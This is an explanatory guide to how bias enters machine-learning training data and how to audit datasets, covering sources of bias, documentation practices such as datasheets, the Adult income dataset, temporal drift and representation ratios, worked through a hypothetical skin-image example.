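# Bias in machine-learning training data: how it gets in and how to check for it

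## What training data is and how it can be biased

Machine learning is a way of building software in which the programmer supplies examples instead of rules. Most people can recognise a face or a rude message but can't write down how they do it, so nobody can code the rule by hand. A learning program searches a large set of examples, usually with the right answers attached, for patterns that go with those answers. The result is a model, and the examples are its training data. Gaps, errors and unwanted patterns in the examples tend to reappear in what the model does.

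### How a model learns from examples

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the steps with a loan-approval system. A team picks some people and records features of each, such as income, occupation and debt history. It also records a label, which is the answer the model must learn to predict. In this case, the label is whether the person repaid an earlier loan. Out of 1,000 records, the team might train on 600, use 100 to compare versions of the model, and keep 300 for a final test.

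Training is a search for a low score. Write x for a person's features, y for the label and f(x) for the model's prediction. A loss function J gives a number for how wrong each prediction is, and the program adjusts f to make the average over the n training examples as small as it can:

average loss = (1/n) × [J(f(x₁), y₁) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If J is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the error rate. The formula has no term for why a pattern exists or whether anyone approves of it. Suppose people from one district repaid less often because lenders had given them worse terms. Then the district helps predict the label, and the model will probably use it because doing so lowers the loss. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that models reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive.

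The language models behind chatbots learn in much the same way, except that nobody has to supply the labels. The first and largest stage of their training, called pretraining, uses a web corpus, a very large collection of text or captioned images that software gathers automatically from the internet. For text, the label is typically the next word. The model mostly learns co-occurrence, meaning which things appear together in the same text or image-caption pair. This is how it links "Paris" to "France", and also how it can learn stereotypes. In data, a stereotype is a statistical link between a social group and a trait, role or judgement, which a model can then apply to individuals. Even simple models that turn words into lists of numbers place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men.

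### Two meanings of "bias"

People use "bias" to mean two different things, often in the same argument. Google's machine-learning glossary defines it both as prejudice or favouritism towards some people or groups and as systematic error that comes from a sampling or reporting procedure. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts systematic error, which skews results in the same direction every time, with random error, which may distort any single result but averages out.

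Biased training data can cause systematic errors that don't disadvantage any social group. In an example from Google's guide for developers, a model learns to classify book reviews as positive or negative from readers' reviews on a popular website. People mostly write reviews when they loved or hated the book, so the training data has few lukewarm reviews, and the model does worse on mild language.

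The same guide gives a contrasting case, a dataset of a city's home prices from the 1960s. Even if every price is correct and no sale is missing, the data reflect the discriminatory lending of that decade, so the unfairness is in the true values rather than in any error.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes societal bias, the gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is, from statistical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the data. In its housing example, racially discriminatory policy produced societal bias, while records that misstate where people live would be statistically biased. Arrest records have both biases. They are statistically biased because they measure crime poorly, and more poorly for some racial groups than for others. But as Mitchell and colleagues point out, even a perfect record of crime would be free only of statistical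 bias, since crime rates and the definition of crime reflect the society behind them.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which is probably the most useful definition for a reviewer. Calling a dataset biased is therefore incomplete until someone names the standard. In the paper's figures for American jobs, women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers are far from women's share of the population, but whether either is unjust depends on a moral standard and on facts that a headcount does not contain.

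### A running example: 10,000 skin images

A hypothetical health service wants to use a model to decide, from a photograph of a patient's skin, whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It has 10,000 images, each labelled "refer" or "do not refer". Of these, 9,500 show patients from group A and 500 show patients from group B. The population it serves is 80% group A and 20% group B.

Those patients are the target population, the people or cases on which the service will use the finished model. A and B are subgroups, parts of the population whose members share one or more attributes. A subgroup can be much narrower, such as women over 60 in group B.

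Group B makes up 20% of the patients but only 5% of the images, and the loss function weights every image equally. A change to the model that corrects 100 mistakes on group A and causes 90 new ones on group B therefore counts as an improvement. Suppose the trained model has subgroup accuracies of 90% on A's images and 60% on B's. On the dataset of 10,000 images, it makes 950 + 200 = 1,150 mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 88.5%. On the actual patients, its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Neither overall figure shows that accuracy on group B is only 60%.

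The model won't necessarily be less accurate on B than on A. If disease looks much the same on everyone's skin, the model may learn most of what it needs for B from the 9,500 images of A. The imbalance is still a reason to check its accuracy on B.

### From the world to the finished dataset

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sorted the sources of harm from a machine-learning system by the stage at which each one enters. They listed six sources, and their 2021 revision lists seven. Three of them concern the data: historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias. A single skin image passes the points where all three can enter, plus two more that the framework does not name separately.

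Historical bias is inequality in the world that an accurate dataset records, so it exists before anyone takes a photograph. If patients in group B have for years waited longer for an appointment, their disease will be further along by the time they are photographed. Even a flawless dataset will then contain few early cases from B, because few reached a doctor.

Data can also be biased because its collectors can't reach everyone. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, data from smartphone apps can under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Skin images from a single private clinic would leave out everyone who could not pay. Collecting more data from the same sources shrinks only the random part of sampling error. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which borrows its account of errors like these from survey research, notes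 that they persist in full in big datasets.

Selection bias is distortion that arises because some cases were more likely than others to enter the dataset. It can occur even among people within reach of the data collection. A hospital may have images only of patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to examine further. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it granted the loan, so applicants it refused have no repayment label. People also select themselves by choosing whether to take part. In one of Google's hypothetical examples, buyers of a rival product are 80% more likely to refuse a phone survey. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" to cover problems of reach, problems of selection, and choosing the wrong population to sample.

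Teams often can't measure the quantity they care about, so they record a proxy instead. "Diagnosed with the condition" stands in for "has the condition", and "arrested" for "committed a crime". Suresh and Guttag say measurement bias arises when the proxy is too crude (a grade average for "successful student"), or when the measurement method or its accuracy differs between groups. Their example of differing methods is a factory where inspectors watch one site more strictly and so find more errors there. With the skin images, the label might be a doctor's past referral decision. If doctors missed more disease in group B, the model will learn to miss it too. The test images carry labels from the same doctors, so the final test will mark those misses as correct.

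Training data also depends on what people think is worth recording. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people record or describe them. For example, if a doctor photographs only the striking cases, the training data will have too few ordinary ones, even though the model will mostly be used on ordinary cases.

Last, the team cleans the data by throwing out blurred or incomplete records and filling in missing values. Schwartz and colleagues list cleaning data, treating outliers and filling gaps among the causes of statistical bias. For example, an automatic quality filter set up on photographs of group A might reject many of group B's as too dark. The 500 images could then be what is left of 900, and nobody could tell from the finished dataset.

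The other four sources in the framework come after the data, or mostly so:

- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups for which the same input means different things. General-purpose tools misread the posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, for example, where words that looked aggressive were a local rapper's lyrics.
- Learning bias: a choice in the training itself widens the gaps between groups. Compressing a model to save space can do this, since it tends to keep what is frequent and lose what is rare.
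- Evaluation bias: the test data does not represent the people on whom the model will be used. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail on them and lose very little of its score.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for something else, as when courts take a tool for predicting future crime and use it to help set the length of a sentence.

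Evaluation bias fits awkwardly in this list because a benchmark is also a dataset, so it can have any of the problems that training data can have.

Sources of bias should be distinguished because a fix for one can be useless against another. Suresh and Guttag describe a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model, trained on human ratings of past job candidates, that rates women as less suitable. He also adds data on more women, but his model does not improve. In the paper's notation, a function s draws the sample from the population, while r and t turn real features and real outcomes, respectively, into recorded ones. Collecting more data changes s, which is where the first model's problem lay. It did not help the second model because the problem was in t, the human rating, which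 was applied to the new records too.

### Representative of what?

Representativeness is how closely the make-up of a dataset matches the target population on the features that matter for the task. It can't be judged until the target population is defined. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The data may have no statistical bias for driving in Pittsburgh but would clearly be biased for driving across the whole United States. Similarly, if the 10,000 skin images were used at a clinic whose patients are 95% A and 5% B, they would match that population perfectly on that one attribute.

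Even when the population is named, "representative" can mean several things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found meanings that run from "typical", through a proportionate match, to coverage or inclusiveness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, show that the last two conflict in practice. A proportionate match keeps the population's proportions, which for the health service means 8,000 images of A and 2,000 of B. Coverage requires only that every relevant part of the population be present, in any proportion, and a team aiming for it might collect 5,000 of each. One strict-sounding version requires at least one observation from every part. The existing dataset meets that requirement with 499 images to spare, so calling a dataset representative can guarantee very little.

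A dataset that accurately represents the population can still give a model little to learn from about small groups. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, pregnant people are 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, so the model sees relatively few of them even if the sample is perfectly representative.

No dataset can match its population on everything. Nobody can check every variable, and Chasalow and Levy add that the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. If the population's distribution is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). People still claim that their datasets are representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset drawn from Wikipedia: "it's representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information." A reviewer should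 want to know which population and attributes such a claim refers to, and where the population figures came from.

Even if the health service does all of this properly, and its 8,000 and 2,000 images match its patients on age and sex too, the data will still contain the late diagnoses in group B, because those patients really were diagnosed late. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more women. Whether that was right is a judgement about what the results are for and whom they might harm, and a better sample would not have settled it.

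*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines data as historically biased when something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic and in principle should not. Whether it should is a judgement, and the paper is explicit that people who disagree about it can disagree about whether the same table is biased. Someone who believes that the recorded differences describe people fairly, and are a legitimate ground for treating them differently, will find no historical bias there.

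People who build a dataset may depart from the real proportions on purpose. Danks and London describe a model for allocating healthcare whose builders train it on the distribution they want, so that it does not help preserve the present one. Such a dataset is statistically biased because its builders were following a moral standard, and a reviewer who checks only the proportions will report the bias as a mistake.

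## Asking about a dataset's age, collection method and original purpose

A dataset's age, collection method and original purpose largely determine which problems to expect, but a reviewer can seldom learn these from the records themselves. A column of incomes looks the same whether it came from a compulsory survey or from people who answered an advertisement. Nothing in a folder of 10,000 skin images shows that a clinic took them to support insurance claims.

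Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a document answering a standard set of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. Most of the questions below correspond to ones in their paper. The last column gives the check to run if the answer is worrying.

| Topic | Question | Worrying answer | What to check next |
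|---|---|---|---|
| Age | When did the events happen, or when did people write the text? | Only a download or release date | Group counts against today's population; stereotypes, if the text is old |
| Age | Has any price, definition or threshold changed since then? | A fixed sum of money, or a diagnosis under old criteria | Labels |
| Age | Did the collection procedure change partway through? | New hospitals, devices or websites joined in the middle | Selection |
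| Method | Who had no chance of getting in? | "It covers all our users" | Group counts |
| Method | Who or what decided which cases went in? | Volunteers, or one doctor's referrals | Selection |
| Method | Who assigned the labels, and did anyone verify them? | "Annotators", with no further detail | Labels |
| Method | What did the team throw away? | "We cleaned the data", and no raw copy exists | Filtering |
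| Purpose | What was the data for, and who paid for it? | Billing, policing or advertising | Labels and selection |
| Purpose | Why did people write or photograph this? | To entertain or impress others | Reporting bias; stereotypes |
| Purpose | Which uses did the makers advise against? | None listed | All of the above |

### Age

Data goes out of date because the things it describes change, which engineers call drift. Sometimes the change can be traced to a decision made on a known date. In 2017 the main American guideline lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. A patient with a reading of 135/85 would therefore not count as hypertensive under the standard used for 2016 records, but would under the one used for 2018 records.

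Language changes more slowly. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025), which trains models on books from 1750 to 1940, dates "dead", as applied to a telephone, to 1882 and "down", in the sense of willing, to 1952. A model trained only on text from before 1940 could not learn the second usage. Social roles change too. In American survey data from 1994, every legally married couple is a man and a woman, because no state allowed same-sex marriage until 2004.

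The best-documented case of an ageing dataset is Adult, which the University of California, Irvine distributes. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one American by 14 features such as age, sex, race and education, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers developing methods to make models fairer had used it in more than 300 papers by the time Ding, Hardt and colleagues examined where it came from in *Retiring Adult* (2021).

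"Retiring Adult" found a problem with the $50,000 income threshold that models trained on the UCI Adult dataset are asked to predict. In 1994 the median American income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women. A program that answers "no" for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time without having learned anything. Compared with always answering "no", a standard model trained on the dataset gained about 9 percentage points in accuracy overall, but less than 4 for either Black people or women. Its accuracy was 85% overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, so anyone who read only those figures would think it worked best for the two disadvantaged groups.

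Ding and colleagues wanted to test other income thresholds on the Adult dataset, but it records only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so they needed to find the original data. Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", and the US Census Bureau publishes several databases. The team compared Adult's columns with more than 400 candidate variables and traced the dataset to the yearly supplement of the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. They then rebuilt a slightly larger version with exact incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000.

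The gaps between groups changed with the threshold, and so did the accuracy that models appeared to lose when the gaps were closed. One common goal is demographic parity, meaning that the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group. Enforcing it reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had therefore tested their methods at a threshold where equality seemed to require little loss of accuracy.

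The proposed replacement draws on the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. It offers five prediction tasks, including employment and health insurance, for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that researchers can compare results with Adult's, but they can also choose other thresholds. Inflation had lowered the real value of $50,000 since 1994, and by 2018 about 37% of the people in the new data earned more than that, compared with roughly 24% in 1994.

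The team also had several years of data, so it could test the effect of age directly. A model trained on 2014 records was slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap in positive predictions between Black and white people hardly changed. Results were much less predictable when a model trained in one state was used in another. For this kind of data, place may therefore matter more than age, at least over four years.

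Newer data did not produce fairer results either. On the 1994 records, a model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones. On the 2018 records, which were over 30 times as numerous, it identified 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 points to 14.8. The later survey recorded a society that was still unequal, and updating a dataset does not remove that kind of historical bias. Adult has also proved hard to retire, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counted it among three datasets that serve as the field's de facto benchmark.

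### How text ages

The same question applies on a larger scale to language models, because their pretraining corpora mix many years of writing. In an early controlled experiment, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made four versions of one web corpus, with cut-offs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on each. For five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, they then trained each model further on labelled examples from a single year and tested it on examples from every year.

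Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 2.8 for each year between the labelled examples and the test. The pretraining effect is small for a single year, but it persisted even when the labelled examples came from the right period, and it was larger when the test was newer than the pretraining text. Models trained on the 2022 text did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years, so the most recent corpus is not best for every use. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, showed no clear pretraining effect, so a trial run on a small model could miss the problem.

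Recent pretraining text doesn't make up for old labels. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) tested models on social media posts and found that their performance declined over time whether or not their pretraining text covered the test period. A reviewer therefore needs the dates of both the pretraining text and the labelled examples, and should probably worry more about the age of the labelled examples.

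The most thorough recent measurement is by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They took three large corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year from 2013 on. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, then the cost of using the wrong year is

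excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

As a made-up example, if a model trained on 2014 text has a loss of 3.1 on 2022 text and a model trained on 2022 text has a loss of 3.0, the excess loss is 0.1. In all three corpora, the excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text, and models did worse when trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse.

Some of that drift came from the crawler, not the web. In 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two, just as Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Another change came from language models. In the two corpora that run past 2022, a detector's estimate of the share of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then rose sharply.

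Test data ages as well. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict each year's score from earlier years' scores, across 19 models and 12 dated test sets. Their error was about a third lower when they used only the most recent year than when they averaged all earlier years, as an undated benchmark score effectively does. Scores moved in both directions, even for the same models. Over time, two GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting scientific citations and better on questions about the news.

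A corpus can contain text much older than its date suggests. According to *Dated Data* (2024), a Common Crawl release from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. In RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the builders had included an up-to-date copy. Because data can be collected long after it was created, Gebru and colleagues ask for both dates.

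Copyright leads some teams to use much older text. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) set out to build a Dutch corpus entirely from text that anyone may reuse, even commercially. They report that the Dutch part of an existing open corpus was mostly about 140 years old. The archive material they added is at least a century old, and they kept it for its historical value although much of it is harmful. About three quarters of their English text, 157 of 207 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), comes from public-domain collections. A team that chooses such a corpus for good legal reasons should expect it to contain old attitudes and should measure the stereotypes in it.

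### Collection method

Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting competition in which the training examples came from Census workers and the official test examples from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. Perfect labels would not have prevented this, because the mismatch was in whose writing was collected.

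Each way of collecting data tends to miss particular people:

- **Random sampling** gives everyone on a list a known chance of selection, so its gaps are the easiest to state. It misses people who aren't on the list, such as those with no address, and people who don't answer. The American Community Survey is unusual because answering is compulsory.
- **Volunteers** need spare time, some interest in the subject and enough trust to take part. A health study that requires travel will lose many of the sickest people.
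- **Administrative records** cover whoever dealt with an institution. That can be nearly everyone for births, and far fewer for a clinic that charges. People who didn't qualify or were afraid to come are absent too, while frequent visitors may appear many times over.
- **Sensors** miss places and people without the device, and may read badly on some who have it. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to give readings that are too high for patients with dark skin.
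- **Paid annotators** more often supply the labels than the cases. Online platforms recruit people with an internet connection, a way to receive payment and a working knowledge of the platform's language. Everyone else has no say in what counts as an insult, for example.
- **Web scraping** misses people who write little online and over-counts those who write a lot. It also misses pages the crawler may not open. van Oort and colleagues note that Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a paywall and sites that opt out in a machine-readable file.

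Datasets usually combine several collection methods. With the skin images, a clinic's appointment system determined who was photographed, a camera produced the picture and a doctor supplied the label. An answer such as "hospital data" covers only the first step, so the reviewer should ask separately how the cases were selected and how they were labelled.

### Original purpose

People record what their job requires, which may not be what a later user of the data needs. Hospital staff, for example, enter billing codes so that an insurer will pay. A condition that brings in no money may never be recorded, and a code that gives the reason for a test may be mistaken for the result. The amount billed is also a poor measure of how ill someone is.

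Police records document what officers did. They contain more entries from the streets that officers patrol most and omit crimes that nobody reported or noticed. They may be good enough for managing officers' workloads, but a model trained on them to predict where crime happens will partly learn where officers patrol.

People post pictures they like on photo-sharing sites, so weddings appear more often than laundry. Because viewers can already see the picture, captions often name the occasion without describing what is visible. Sharing a portrait with relatives also doesn't mean consenting to its use in training a face-recognition system.

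Reusing a dataset can go wrong even when its records contain no errors. Harrison and Rubinfeld, for example, published the Boston house-price data in 1978 in a study of what people would pay for cleaner air, and one column is calculated from the share of Black residents in each district. The dataset then became a standard exercise in predicting prices. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists it as deprecated, available so that researchers can reproduce old results but unsuitable for most other purposes. All 768 records in the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset describe adult women from one Native American community with a very high rate of diabetes. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice task, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020).

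Researchers routinely use datasets built for other tasks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. For each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition or translation, they calculated the share of dataset use that involved data built for a different task. The median share was 57.8% across all tasks, 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. In one extreme case, only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset developed for that purpose.

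In the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets were made for that task, so purpose-built data was available. Researchers still used it less than the famous datasets, probably because results on a famous benchmark are easier to publish. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded use, so a flaw in one popular dataset can end up in many models.

Koch and colleagues note that their figures come from a partly crowd-sourced catalogue and combine two practices: adding new labels suited to the new task, and using a dataset exactly as it is. The second seems riskier because nobody has had to look at the examples again, though new labels won't add people who were missing from the start. Koch and colleagues don't treat borrowing as a fault in itself, and reviewers shouldn't either. But because datasets get borrowed, a dataset's popularity doesn't show what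 it was made for.

People can keep using a dataset even after it is withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* describes one that was taken down in June 2019 after a newspaper investigation. The following year, copies were still free to download and appearing in publications.

### Putting the answers on record

Datasheets group their questions by stage: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still change, and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. For the skin images, a useful entry would be "photographs taken at two clinics between 2015 and 2019 to accompany referral letters; one dermatologist added the labels in 2021", not just "collected 2015–2019".

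Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in the same year, do a similar job for text and speech. They mainly record who the speakers and annotators were, which variety of a language they used and in what situation. *Data Cards* (2022) describes a shorter, structured format for readers in different roles. It emphasizes recording facts that nobody could work out from the data alone and marking what is unknown. Croissant, which is more recent, puts such information in a form that software can read.

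In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked how completely the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites were filled in, in work that first appeared in 2023. Of these pages, 95 described tasks the data had already been used for, but only 57 gave the dataset's original purpose, 53 explained how the data was acquired, 19 gave the time frame of collection, and two named a use to avoid.

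A larger, newer study also found that collection dates are often missing. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 dataset papers and found an average of 19.2 per paper. Over 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% gave a time frame for collection. These percentages are approximate because a language model extracted the fields from 500 of the papers and nobody checked its output. Still, the contrast with the download pages suggests that a reviewer who wants to know a dataset's limitations should find the paper as well.

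*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets, had a description page with any content in March 2023. Popular datasets were much better documented. Among datasets with a page, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on bias, social impact and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) sampled 321 pages and found some content in only 17% of the sections on how the creators made the data and 9% of those on considerations for its use.

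People tend to fill in the fields on a site's form and leave out other information. Rondina and colleagues found licence terms for every dataset on the two sites whose forms display them, and for about half of those on Hugging Face. *AtlasNLP* (2026) points out that Hugging Face has no field for the country or population that a dataset represents. Its field for the uploader's region seems mostly to reflect account defaults, so it is not a reliable indication of where the data came from.

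Conferences have started to require this documentation. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found a machine-readable record for 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For 2026, the conference also requires the fields on responsible use. Software can now draft these entries, which saves work, but Gebru and colleagues think creators should write them by hand because the purpose is to make them reflect.

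A complete record can still be wrong, or accurate for the dataset as a whole but not for every part of it. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that conference rules mostly require description when they could require measurements of quality. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) discusses a collection of extreme speech from four countries that has an exemplary data statement. In the Kenyan part, the agreement score for the labels was 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Readers couldn't learn this from the statement because it described the collection as a whole. Reviewers should ask for separate answers for each country or group wherever the collection differed.

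### When nobody knows the answers

Often there is no record of a dataset's age, collection method or original purpose. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of nearly two million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the site's metadata, and that about a third of the 3,338 datasets it examined had no description file. Asking an outside expert doesn't help much. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a template for describing other people's machine-translation datasets, drops or softens several questions because an outside expert will rarely know how the creators collected or cleaned the data.

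A dataset's creators may remember these details. Ding and colleagues got answers about the Adult dataset from the two people who had made it some 25 years earlier, and van Oort and colleagues interviewed creators or collectors as part of assessing each source. The best time to ask about purchased data is before paying, when the buyer can make the answers a condition of the contract. For some systems, the law requires a record of the data's origin and purpose.

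If nobody answers, a team can trace the dataset's sources and examine its contents. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections back to the original websites, human writers or machine-generated text. Image files often carry a date and a camera model, and the latest event that a text mentions gives its earliest possible date. If a web corpus contains the phrase "as a large language model", part of it is almost certainly from after late 2022.

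Reading examples is more useful than it might seem. Van Oort and colleagues ran a sample of each source through their cleaning software and looked closely at the items near the cut-off for removal, to see the worst of what would get through. They then rated each source for risk. They could exclude a source with a bad rating, and they trained the model fewer times on one with a middling rating.

The record should list anything still unknown as "unknown". A cautious reviewer then assumes the worst plausible answer and runs the check it calls for. Suppose the health service bought its 10,000 skin images from a broker who can't say which clinics they came from. It could photograph 300 of its own current patients, have specialists label the pictures and test the model on them. If it took patients as they came, only about 60 would be from group B, and a measured accuracy of 60% on them could be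 off by 12 points either way. Choosing 150 from each group would cut that margin to about 8 points. If the service can't run even this test, it has no good grounds for using the model to decide who sees a specialist.

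## Measuring which groups are in the data

How a team collected its data suggests who might be missing. To find out whether they are, and to what extent, a reviewer has to count each group in the data and compare the counts with a population.

### The representation ratio

For the skin images, the work goes like this:

1. Name the target population. Here it is the patients whom the service expects to photograph, which isn't the same as everyone in the region.
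2. Choose attributes that could affect the task. Skin tone changes how a rash looks in a photograph, and age changes which diseases are likely. The camera may matter too.
3. Find reference figures. The service's own appointment records are better than a census, unless it hopes to reach people who never got an appointment.
4. Count the subgroups and their combinations, in patients as well as in images.
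5. Divide each group's share of the data by its share of the population.

The last step gives the representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the dataset ÷ share of the target population

Group B has 5% of the images and 20% of the patients, so its ratio is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Group A's ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the images matches its share of the patients.

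There is no standard cut-off between a good ratio and a bad one, and the ratio does not reflect the size of the dataset. With a ratio of 0.25, a dataset of 10 million images would still have 500,000 from B, which is probably plenty, while a perfectly matched dataset of 200 images would have 40. The reviewer should therefore record the counts as well as the ratios.

Combinations of groups need their own count because a dataset can have the right total for each group and still lack people who belong to both. If half the patients in a dataset are women and a fifth belong to group B, about a tenth should be women from group B, but a dataset with those totals could contain none.

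### Children in medical scans

When a group's share of the data is divided by a reference share, the choice of reference can change the ratio a great deal. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets of medical scans. In the 117 with enough information about age, children made up 0.93% of patients (4,558 of 489,743). An earlier version of the paper compared a nearly identical share with children's 22% share of the American population, which gives a ratio of 0.04. The later version used children's 4% share of imaging examinations at seven American healthcare systems, which gives 0.23.

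Children are badly under-represented by either figure. For software that reads scans, 4% is the better reference because the target population is people who get scanned, although it counts examinations and the datasets count patients. The study was later published in a journal with updated numbers of 6,026 children among 512,608 patients. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study, returned to the 22% figure for comparison.

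A single ratio also hides large differences between types of scan. The hospital reports about 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray and 317 in CT. In the 2025 version, 70% of the children's X-rays came from one dataset made for estimating bone age, so a team building a chest X-ray tool would find far fewer useful examples than the X-ray total implies.

Erdman and colleagues also trained models to detect an enlarged heart using four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays, then tested the models on X-rays of healthy children under 11. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart (the correlation with age was −0.93). Young children's hearts are naturally larger relative to their chests, so a healthy child's X-ray looks like that of an adult with an enlarged heart. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not remove the problem.

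### Too few people to test on

Under-representation does damage a second time when the team tests the model. Suppose it holds out 10% of each group, which gives 950 images of A and 50 of B, and the model gets 10% wrong in both, or 95 and 5 images. Another 50 images of B would probably have given a different number. The 95% Wilson interval is a range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed error rate p on n images, it is

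[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For A the interval is about 8% to 12%, and for B about 4% to 21%. The model's error rate could be twice as high on B as on A without this test showing it. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works well for large groups but is inaccurate for small ones. If the model made no mistakes on B's 50 images, the simple formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 7%.

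Estimates for narrower subgroups are even less certain. If 12% of B's images show women over 60, the held-out set has about six such images, too few to establish much. The interval also assumes that the images are independent. Photographs of the same patient are not, so a careful team counts patients rather than images and keeps all of one patient's images on the same side of the split.

### Matching the population or taking equal numbers

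A team that can choose its data has to decide whether group B should make up 20% of it, as in the population, or half. Matching the population makes the average training loss an estimate of the average loss on real patients, which is the quantity training should minimise. It also tends to keep predicted probabilities in line with real rates. Equal numbers give B as much weight as A in the average loss and give the model more varied examples of B. But the health service would need to find 9,000 more images of B or discard 9,000 of A, and whether the model would then do better on B depends on why it was failing.

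Whether a dataset is balanced also depends on how its groups are defined. FairFace, a face dataset described in *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), balances seven racial groups, including separate ones for East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. If those two groups were merged, the same images would no longer be balanced.

For testing, the choice is easier because a team can sample the groups equally and then weight their error rates 80/20 to get the overall rate for real patients. The table shows the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, for 1,000 test images when the true error rate is 10% in both groups.

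| Test images (A / B) | Group A | Group B | All patients, weighted 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50, as in the dataset | ±1.9 | ±8.3 | ±2.3 |
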